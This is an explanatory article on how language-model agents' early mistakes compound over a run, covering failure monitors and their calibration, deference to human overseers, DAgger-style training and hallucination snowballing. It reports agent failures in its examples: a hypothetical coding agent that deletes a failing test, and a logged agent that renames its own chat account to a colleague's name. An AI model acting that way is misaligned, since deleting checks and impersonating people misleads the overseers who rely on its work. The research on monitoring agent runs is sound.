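# Self-induced distribution shift and compounding errors in language-model agents

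## Agents, trajectories and the signals used to judge them

A language-model agent is a computer program that completes a task by having a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) choose a series of actions. These may be file edits, database queries, web searches or messages to people. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so an early mistake can spoil much of the later work. *Self-induced distribution shift* is the change that an agent's own actions cause in the states it later encounters. *Compounding error* occurs when one error makes later errors more likely or more serious. Many researchers have recently studied whether a monitor could detect either one while the agent is still working, early enough for someone to intervene.

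### The agent loop

An agent starts with a task in plain language, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. The model reads the task and writes an action. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the action and returns an observation, such as the output of a command or an error message. The action and observation are added to a history, which the model reads before writing the next action. *ReAct* (2022), the paper behind a pattern that many agents follow, added "thoughts" to the loop, which are reasoning that doesn't affect the environment and so produces no observation. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at one task, and a prefix is the part that has happened so far, which is all that a live monitor has access to.

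*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the agent loop, where Eᵢ is the state of the environment at turn i, Aᵢ is the action and Oᵢ is the observation. The agent draws Aᵢ from a probability distribution that depends on Eᵢ₋₁ and Oᵢ₋₁. The environment then changes by a fixed rule, Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ), and the new observation depends on Aᵢ and Eᵢ. E consists of the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, and the system's database, which it can see only through tool calls. The agent's earlier actions therefore affect the current turn through both the log and any changes they made to the database.

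### State, observation and belief

Compounding errors often start in the part of the environment that the agent cannot read directly. For example, a coding agent has to repair a function that computes delivery dates. The repository contains two copies of the file, and the program uses only one. The agent edits the unused copy, and the editor returns the message "file saved". This observation is accurate, but the true state of the environment is that the bug is still there. The agent believes it has fixed the bug, so it rewrites three other files to match the new behaviour and deletes a failing test as out of date. Those later steps would make sense only if the bug were fixed.

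*Belief Memory* (2026), following work by Kaelbling and colleagues from 1998, defines belief in the strict decision-theoretic sense, as a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far. In the example, the agent might assign 80% to "I edited the live copy" and 20% to "I edited the dead one". If the test fails 95% of the time after an edit to the dead copy and 10% of the time after an edit to the live one, a failing test should raise that 20% to about 70%.

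Many language-model agents keep no such ledger. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, which appends every action and observation to the history and leaves the model to infer the state from it each time, so its belief about the state stays implicit. Researchers have to elicit that belief by questioning the model or by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, as it moved through a text grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that something blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway. These cases show that a correct belief does not guarantee an action that fits it,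 but three are too few to show how often this happens.

### How a run goes wrong

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They contrasted it with shift that would have happened anyway. A crash predictor that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads faces ordinary shift, whereas a news recommender whose choices drive some readers away has changed its own audience. Such a change may be harmless or even intended. For example, a good collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the crash it predicted. Similarly, an agent that fixes a bug puts the repository in a new state. Unlike a passive model, an agent encounters the effects of its output within a single run. *Can Agents Generalize to the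 Open World?* (2026) explains that a disturbed observation at one step enters the history, and every later decision is conditioned on it.

Errors compound when what happens at step 5 of a run makes a mistake at step 30 more likely or harder to undo. Errors can also accumulate without compounding. An agent with an independent 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 50 steps finishes without one only 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), even though no mistake makes another more likely.

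*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent never recovered from an early error. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing cloned and the account still under the wrong name.

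A chat window with no answer in it yet is a very ordinary state for an office agent, so this failure differs from one in which the agent's earlier actions bring it to a state its training did not prepare it for, such as a repository full of half-renamed modules that import each other in circles. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that plan by simulating the future. It lists compounding error, in which small deviations push the simulated run ever further from reality, separately from "state aliasing", in which two different real states, such as two nearly identical web pages, look the same to the system. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives an example of misjudging an ordinary state, in which an agent asked to change file permissions assumes that certain files belong to the user and leaves them out without checking the ownership data.

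The model's internals may reflect that a state is strange, and a monitor could look for this signal. There may be no such signal when the model misjudges an ordinary state.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with learning, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task and remains however good the model is. Machine learning long treated uncertainty as nearly a synonym for probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to formalize the distinction.

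*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual formula, which splits the total uncertainty of a prediction into the average uncertainty within each plausible model (aleatoric) and the disagreement between the models (epistemic). Suppose an agent has to predict whether deleting a table will break a nightly job, and two models of the system fit its experience equally well. If one model puts the chance of breakage at 100% and the other at 0%, the averaged forecast is 50%. Its entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, is one bit, and all of it is epistemic because reading the job's code would settle the matter. If both models give 50%, the averaged forecast and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

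A single confidence number cannot distinguish these cases, though they call for different responses. An agent that doesn't know a fact has reason to look it up or hand the decision over, while an agent given an ambiguous request has reason to ask the user what they meant. A deployed language model is one fixed set of weights, with no other models whose predictions could differ from its own. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula, applied literally, then sets the epistemic part to zero and counts all uncertainty as noise. The distinction is even less clear for agents, because an agent can reduce the noise from an unreliable tool by calling it again. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the two-way split does not help in developing such agents.

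### Deferring to a person

*Deference* means handing a decision to a person or another overseer instead of acting. One natural proposal is that an agent should defer when its epistemic uncertainty is high. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists a practical version, escalating to a human when confidence is low, among the responses to distribution shift. The detailed theory of deference covers idealised learners, not language models.

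Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a reward-seeking agent with a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The agent weights candidate world models by how well they have predicted events. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of its belief (say, 95%), then plans for the best worst-case result across them. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

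The learner's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that with β close enough to 1 the learner will, with high probability, never itself cause an event that has not happened before. For each such event, the collection contains a model that agrees with the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience can rule that model out before the event has happened, so a pessimistic learner either avoids the event or defers to the mentor. The guarantee covers disasters that nobody thought to describe in advance, provided that a program could recognise them within the theorem's limits on computation. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the candidate models, and the required computation is intractable in general.

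*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses a simpler trigger. Its learner imitates a demonstrator by giving each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading models of the demonstrator, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives "edit" 0.9 and "delete" 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the minima are 0.6 and 0.1, so the learner asks 30% of the time. If both models give 0.5 and 0.5, the minima add up to 1 and it never asks, although the demonstrator's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Only disagreement between the models, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, makes the learner ask. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients, the learner asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps and no client left, though most steps called for no recommendation.

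Some outside help seems unavoidable where errors are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe two untried actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. No learner can tell them apart without trying one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in general an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that if the mentor's policy is learnable in the standard sense, the algorithm can avoid catastrophe while its rate of queries falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to earning high reward as well as avoiding catastrophe.

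Its learner asks for help in states that are far, by some distance measure, from any it has met, and assumes that knowledge carries over between nearby states. The two copies of the delivery-date file break that assumption because they are almost identical, yet editing one fixes the bug and editing the other does nothing. A language-model agent also lacks both a weighted collection of world models and a reliable measure of distance between states, so any trigger for deference has to use a proxy for them.

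### What a warning has to do

A useful stand-in must flag the right runs early enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They found that the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and that the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run with both of those values, the fault comes at about step 9 and the symptom more than 30 steps later, so a confidence score for the final answer comes after most of the damage.

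In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor could therefore have used this evidence to give a warning. It is unclear how many successful runs it would also have flagged, because the sample included only failures and successful runs may contain plenty of contradictory evidence too. A monitor that flags every run catches every failure but is useless, because each interruption takes a person's time and can disturb a run that would have succeeded.

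Researchers have proposed several signals for the job:

- Token-level confidence is a score computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it produced.
- Verbal confidence is a number that the model states when asked how likely it is to be right.
- Agreement between repeated samples measures how often the model gives the same answer, or picks the same action, when it starts several times from the same point.
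- An outcome predictor is a separate model that learns from past runs to estimate, from a prefix, the chance that the current run will succeed.
- A probe, besides recovering beliefs, can look in the hidden activations for signs that the run is failing.
- An external check tests the environment itself, for example by running a unit test or querying a database, and does not ask the agent's opinion.

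Practical limits narrow the choice of signal. Oh and colleagues note that the providers of most leading models do not consistently release word probabilities, and that repeated sampling takes too much compute over long runs. They add that verbal confidence takes little compute but lacks theoretical backing and tends to inflate as the history grows. In the delivery-date example, running the program would expose the bug however confident the model was, if somebody had thought to write that check.

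### Calibration and AUROC

Nearly every comparison of these signals uses two measures. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the runs to which a well-calibrated monitor gives a 30% risk of failure, about 30% fail. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Here are six invented runs with the risk of failure that three monitors assign to each.

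| Run | Outcome | Monitor X | Monitor Y | Monitor Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.10 |
| B | failed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.09 |
| C | succeeded | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.05 |
| D | failed | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| E | succeeded | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| F | succeeded | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.03 |

Monitor X is perfectly calibrated because it gives every run a failure risk of one half, and half of the runs fail. Monitor Y is also perfectly calibrated, because two of the three runs it rates at 2/3 fail, as does one of the three it rates at 1/3. Monitor Z is badly calibrated, because its average stated risk is 6.5% but half of the runs fail.

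AUROC compares each failed run with each successful one, which makes nine pairs here. A pair counts for one point if the failed run has the higher score and half a point if the two tie. Monitor X ties all nine pairs, so its AUROC is 4.5 out of 9, or 0.5. Under Monitor Y, runs A and B each score higher than E and F and tie with C, for 2.5 points each, while D scores lower than C and ties with E and F, for 1 point. The total is 6 out of 9, or 0.67. Monitor Z scores every failed run higher than every successful one, so its AUROC is 1.0.

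Monitor Z ranks the runs perfectly, but a rule that calls a person whenever the risk passes 50% would never fire on its scores. With the threshold at 6%, the rule catches all three failures without a false alarm. No threshold would fix Monitor X. Monitor Y has a different weakness. If runs A to C were attempts at a hard task and D to F at an easy one, it could reach its AUROC of 0.67 by scoring the task alone. Researchers therefore distinguish pooled AUROC, computed over runs of many tasks, from within-task AUROC, computed over attempts at the same task.

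Calibration is more complicated for agents because a monitor may produce a new estimate at every step. Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately, because overconfidence late in a run and underconfidence early on can cancel out in the average.

Real signals do much worse than Monitor Z. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports miscalibration in a language model playing a game with hidden information. The model was right in only 1 of the 62 captures it made at high stated confidence. Four other configurations showed the same pattern more weakly. Oh and colleagues tested ranking with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in two domains of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Token-level scores had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.66, and verbal confidence had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.69. Those scores used the complete run, which a live monitor never has.

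## The view that mistakes lead agents into unfamiliar states

One account of how agents fail comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn to act by copying an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, researchers record an expert and train a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Developers often train language-model agents in a similar way, by fine-tuning a small model on the runs of a stronger one. But an expert rarely gets into the situations that a learner's mistakes produce, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from them.

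*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a driver cloned from a human player kept falling off a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not help, because nearly all the laps looked alike and showed no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The player cloned from it often ended up right against an obstacle, a position it had never seen the expert in, and stayed stuck.

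### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the loss from such mistakes. Suppose a task has T steps and the learner can lose at most one point per step. If the learner departs from the expert's action with probability e in the states that the expert visits, it can lose up to e × T² points more than the expert over the whole run.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Assume that the learner is lost for good after its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is e(1−e)^(t−1), because the learner must get t−1 steps right and then one wrong. It loses that step and every later one, which makes T−t+1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

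T·e + (T−1)·e(1−e) + … + 1·e(1−e)^(T−1).

Each factor of (1−e) is at most 1, so the sum is at most e × (T + (T−1) + … + 1), or e × T(T+1)/2. With e = 0.01 and T = 50, this upper limit is 0.01 × 1,275 = 12.75 lost steps, and the exact sum is about 10.9. A learner that could undo every mistake immediately would lose 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 steps.

| Steps in the run | Loss if the learner undoes each mistake at once | Loss if it never recovers from the first | Upper limit, e × T(T+1)/2 |
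|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 12.75 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 50.5 |

Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the upper limit, because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it.

Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each output from the one before. A model that is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output can make about 9.4 mistakes in 50 outputs when it has to predict from its own previous output. Language models also generate text from their own earlier output. However, the quadratic bound assumes an error rate e that a learner may not have in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic loss, a learner that clones a single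 run of the expert loses nothing.

### DAgger

If the recordings lack the states that the learner's mistakes lead to, the obvious remedy is to get the expert's advice in those states. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm records each state together with the expert's action.
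2. A model trains on these records to predict the expert's action.
3. The model performs the task itself, mistakes included. In every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there, but the model's own action is the one that takes effect.
4. The algorithm adds the new records to the old ones and trains a new model on all of them.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the model that does best on validation runs.

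In step 3 the expert may also take some of the actions, which stops a weak early model from filling the dataset with useless states. The guarantee requires the expert's average share of the actions to fall to zero over the rounds, so that the training states become those the learner reaches on its own.

In Super Tux Kart, with one lap of training per round, the DAgger driver never fell off the track after 15 rounds, while a driver trained with an earlier method, SMILe, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the best DAgger player covered an average distance of about 3,030 on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long, and the cloned player stopped improving as the expert data grew. DAgger's gain over cloning was small in a handwriting task (85.5% of characters read correctly, against 83.6%), where the model affected its input only through its guess at the previous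 letter. A language-model agent has much more influence over its input, because its history consists almost entirely of its own actions and their results.

### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy errs with average probability e in the states it reaches itself, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most u × e × T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner chooses the first 0, 1, 2, ..., T actions and the expert chooses the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the loss only if its action there differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability e, and the change then adds at most u. The T changes therefore add at most u × e × T.

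With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 0.5 points if u is 1 and 2.5 points if u is 5. If a single action can ruin the whole run, u is 50 and the bound is 25 points, or e × T². The linear bound therefore depends on *recoverability*, meaning that an expert who took over after a mistake could soon get back on course.

A coding agent that edits the wrong file under version control can recover, because one command restores the file. If it deletes a database table that has no backup, even an expert can't restore the table. Since u is a maximum over all possible wrong actions, one irreversible command available to the agent makes u large, even if the agent almost never uses it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive environments.

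One proposal is for the expert to take over only when the learner's intended action would lose more than a threshold of p points. The resulting bound is p × T + δ × e × T², where δ is the share of states in which the expert has to step in. With p = 0.02 and δ = 0.04, the bound for the 50-step example falls from 25 points to 2. The quadratic term nearly disappears if such mistakes are rare, even though some of them may be irreversible. The rule requires a way to estimate the loss from an action before the learner takes it.

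### When querying the expert helps

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether compounding is a flaw of cloning or part of the problem itself. They considered a task with a finite set of S states and a learner with N recorded runs of an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Cloning loses at most about S × T²/N, ignoring constant factors. They proved that in the worst case no learner can do better, even if it can query the expert at every state it visits during N practice runs. The learner will not visit some states during practice, so it won't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads. In the worst-case problem, these states lead to large losses. This result doesn't contradict the linear bound for DAgger, which assumes recoverability.

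A learner can do better if it knows exactly how the environment responds to actions. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. It copies the expert in states that the recordings cover and, in other states, chooses actions that keep the overall mix of states close to the expert's. The loss falls to about S × T^1.5/N, a tenfold improvement for a run of 100 steps, again ignoring constants.

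Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning itself often avoids the quadratic growth in error if the model is trained on the log loss. This loss gives a larger penalty when the model assigned less probability to the expert's action, and language models are already trained on it.

The reason lies in how mistakes are spread over runs. Suppose again that the learner errs on 1% of steps in 50-step runs and never recovers from a mistake. If half of the runs contain exactly one mistake, at a random step, the average loss is 12.75 steps. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others are perfect, the average loss is 0.5 steps. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first case because it uses only the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues prove that training with log loss limits the share of runs that contain any mistake.

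With n expert runs, a deterministic expert and a set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert's, their bound on the loss is 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n, which holds with probability 1−δ. R is the highest total reward a run can earn. The number of steps, T, does not appear in the formula. If every step is worth a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. If a run earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, R is 1 and the length of the run has no effect on the bound. The proof uses the fact that a learner and a deterministic expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so an error measured on the expert's runs also applies to the learner's.

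Foster and colleagues also construct a two-state problem in which every learner, including one that queries the expert, loses at least on the order of T/n, even though a single wrong action loses at most one point. So without further assumptions about the candidate policies, querying the expert has no general advantage over cloning with the log loss. They tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled to be comparable across run lengths, and the gap between clone and expert did not grow with longer runs. Their simplified tests on language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

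### Which assumptions hold for language-model agents

Rajaraman and colleagues assume that nothing learned in one state carries over to another. A language-model agent's state is its whole history, which almost never repeats, so the number of states, S, is extremely large and their bound is not useful in practice. The harm in their worst case comes from arbitrary behaviour in unseen states. Language models do generalise to unseen histories, but how well they do so after a mistake is an open question.

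Some of the conditions in Foster and colleagues' result fit agents well. An agent uses the same weights at every step, which keeps the set of candidate policies from growing with the length of the run. (DAgger can still beat cloning when each step has a separate policy.) Many agent benchmarks also score a run as a pass or a fail, so R is 1.

A teacher model usually samples its actions at random, so a random expert is more realistic than a deterministic one. Foster and colleagues show that with a random expert, the loss in general shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. For pass-or-fail tasks, the number of recordings needed still doesn't depend on the run length T, but if every step earns reward, it can grow with T² again.

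The most doubtful condition is that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. A small model trained on the runs of a much larger one may be unable to reproduce its behaviour with any amount of training, and Foster and colleagues do not study that case thoroughly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses this case, treats quadratic compounding as the obstacle to cloning, and turns to interactive methods. The bound also depends on the size of the candidate set. For a model with billions of adjustable weights and a few hundred recorded runs, log|Π|/n is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether cloned agents suffer from unfamiliar states.

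### DAgger for coding agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on software engineering in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the students were two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. All three worked in the OpenHands harness. The students trained on 2,338 real GitHub issues from SWE-Gym, with 100 more held out for testing. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, another set of real issues, in which an agent resolves a task only if its patch passes hidden tests. Li and colleagues used 466 of its 500 tasks because the rest would not build in their setup.

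At each turn of a training run, either the teacher or the student was chosen to act by a weighted random draw. The teacher also supplied an action for every state, and the student trained to reproduce it. The training had five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. In a second variant, the student acted alone for up to 40 turns, and then the teacher completed the run.

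Li and colleagues compared these methods with three others. The cloning baseline was trained on 684 teacher runs whose patches passed the tests. Reinforcement learning used only the test results as a reward, on a smaller set of 293 tasks. In on-policy distillation, the student acted alone throughout and was trained using the probabilities the teacher gave to the student's words. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

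| Training method | 4B student, held-out SWE-Gym | 4B student, SWE-bench Verified | 8B student, held-out SWE-Gym | 8B student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student first, teacher completes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
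| Teacher and student mixed by turn | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

The turn-by-turn mixture scored highest in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat distillation by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 points at 8B, or about 18 and 17 tasks. On the held-out tasks, its one-point lead over distillation for the 4B student is a single task. Most of the improvement came from cloning alone, which raised the 4B student from 11.2% to 22.9%, and the mixture added another 4.4 points.

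The 8B student also scored higher than SWE-Gym-32B (29.8% to 20.6%) but lower than two other 32B systems (34.4% and 36.6%). These systems were trained on different data, and some used different harnesses.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each 4B student diverged from the teacher in states the student itself reached. They ran each student once on each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks and computed the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how differently the two models predict the next word. For the cloned student, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. For the mixture, it stayed near 0.10. Li and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the teacher's runs do not cover the states the student reaches. Overfitting to a fixed set of teacher runs could cause the same rise, and also measuring the divergence on fresh teacher runs would help separate the two explanations.

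This experiment is a weaker test of the unfamiliar-states view than its name suggests. The teacher took at least 60% of turns, so the probability that the student took five turns in a row from any given point was at most about 1% (0.4 to the fifth power). Training therefore rarely included long chains of the student's own mistakes, which a deployed agent has no teacher to interrupt. Li and colleagues also discarded runs that ended without a valid patch, and these probably included many of the worst failures. DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this schedule because it requires the teacher's share of turns to fall to zero.

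On-policy distillation trained entirely on states the student reached itself, yet it beat cloning by only 0.5 points at 4B and 2.8 at 8B on SWE-bench Verified. If lack of exposure to those states were the whole problem, it should have done better than the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to early student runs, which often fail and so waste the teacher's signal on dead ends. The mixture leads students into some states they reach themselves and also shows them how a competent agent continues from there. That fits the view that cloned agents fail to learn recovery, but on-policy distillation and the mixture also use different training signals, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the states.

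The result covers small open-weight students and one kind of work. The method also needs a stronger teacher that can give good advice in the messy states a student creates. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger teacher.

### What follows for uncertainty

If agents fail because their mistakes take them into unfamiliar states, an estimate of unfamiliarity should rise when a run goes wrong. A monitor could then act on that rise without knowing what the mistake was. Liu and colleagues describe imitation-learning systems that already work this way, asking a person for help when a state is novel or risky. They note that the criteria for asking are heuristics with no theoretical guarantee.

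The quadratic argument defines e as the error rate in states that the expert visits, so the learner makes its first mistake in a familiar state. An estimate of unfamiliarity could stay low at that step and rise only when the consequences appear. In the delivery-date example, there would be no reason for the estimate to rise when the agent edited the unused copy, but it might rise during the rewrites that followed.

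Novelty alone would be a poor sign of a mistake, because almost every history is new to the agent and even a successful repair puts the repository in a state that nobody has seen before. The view therefore predicts that, among several attempts by the same model at the same task, unfamiliarity should rise more in the failed attempts than in the successful ones. Li and colleagues' divergence measure comes close to measuring unfamiliarity, but it requires the teacher's predictions, and they averaged it over all runs, so their results cannot show whether failed runs diverged more.

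DAgger-style training should also weaken the signal by making the states that follow a mistake more familiar, so the remaining failures would be harder to detect this way. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures of their trained students. The 4B student trained with the turn-by-turn mixture submitted a patch on 97.9% of tasks. Of the patches that failed, 15.9% had syntax or runtime errors, 19.7% changed the wrong file and 64.4% were simply wrong solutions. An agent that has just submitted a tidy but wrong patch may be in a state that looks much like the end of a successful run.

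## The view that agents go wrong in states that look familiar

On a second account, many agents fail by misjudging an ordinary state, without ever reaching a strange one. The office agent did this when it waited for a reply from the wrong colleague. Agents' confidence in each action can be high even when they make such mistakes.

### What token-level confidence measures

A model computes the probability of each token in an action from the text in its history. Token-level confidence therefore measures how well the action fits that text, not whether the text describes the environment correctly.

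Suppose an agent has to move a settings file to a new folder and then tell a program where to find it. The agent runs a script that prints 200 lines. In 30% of runs, one of those lines reports that the move failed, but the agent overlooks it. In every run, the agent writes "the file was moved" and points the program to the new folder. If the file was moved, this last action is right 98% of the time. If not, it is always wrong, because the new folder is empty. The action is therefore right in about 69% of runs (0.7 × 0.98), but the model assigns its tokens a probability of 0.98 because "the file was moved" is already in the history.

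A model that still gave a 30% probability to a move having failed could show that doubt in its next action, for instance by giving some probability to a command that lists the folder's contents. Once the model has written down as a fact that the move succeeded, most of that probability can disappear.

In 1,000 such runs, the next action is right 686 times and wrong 314 times, but the score is always 0.98. Like Monitor X's constant score, it cannot separate the wrong actions from the right ones, even if recalibrated to 0.69. Repeated sampling has the same weakness if every sample starts after the false sentence, because all the samples build on it. Checking the folder itself would expose the failure.

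The example assumes that the model treats its own sentence as settled despite the evidence against it. Experiments on chatbots and agents have tested how often models do this.

### Hallucination snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied the problem in single answers. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before working out the answer. ChatGPT was right about 40% of the time and GPT-4 about 17%.

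Both models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made these mistakes to stay consistent with their first word. However, every claim the researchers checked was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise these percentages.

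Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers still involved snowballing, because a false intermediate step could now start it.

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when it is the model's own, its "blind spot" is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

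Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data whose example answers almost never contain corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and many agents now run on such models.

Tsui inserted the errors behind these figures, and the models might never have made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they did make when the same errors appeared in the user's message. This is a lower bound on how often a model overlooks a mistake it is able to catch. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, 67% and 87%, but they asked about one isolated claim at a time, which is an easier test.

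Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may avoid part of the problem, because each agent receives the others' output as outside input. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In a four-stage pipeline of agents, gpt-4o's rate of detecting false claims fell by 21.1 percentage points between the first stage and the last, as a checkable fact became part of an approved conclusion. Checks between the stages, using the same tools as a check at the end, reduced the survival of false claims by 42.2 points.

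*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), which studies agents that look up documents, calls this pattern "local coherence under global falsity". Each stage agrees with the one before it, so a detector that looks for incoherence finds none. In a related result, *MedBench v5* (2026) reports that withholding or delaying evidence had little effect on how often clinical models introduced unsupported claims, but made the models more likely to keep those claims and reason from them in later turns. An explicit contradiction sometimes made a model more cautious but did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

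### Belief inertia

In an agent's run, the contradiction usually appears in an observation. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang and colleagues studied agents that ignore such observations, mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table, then writes that it still needs to find one and goes off to search.

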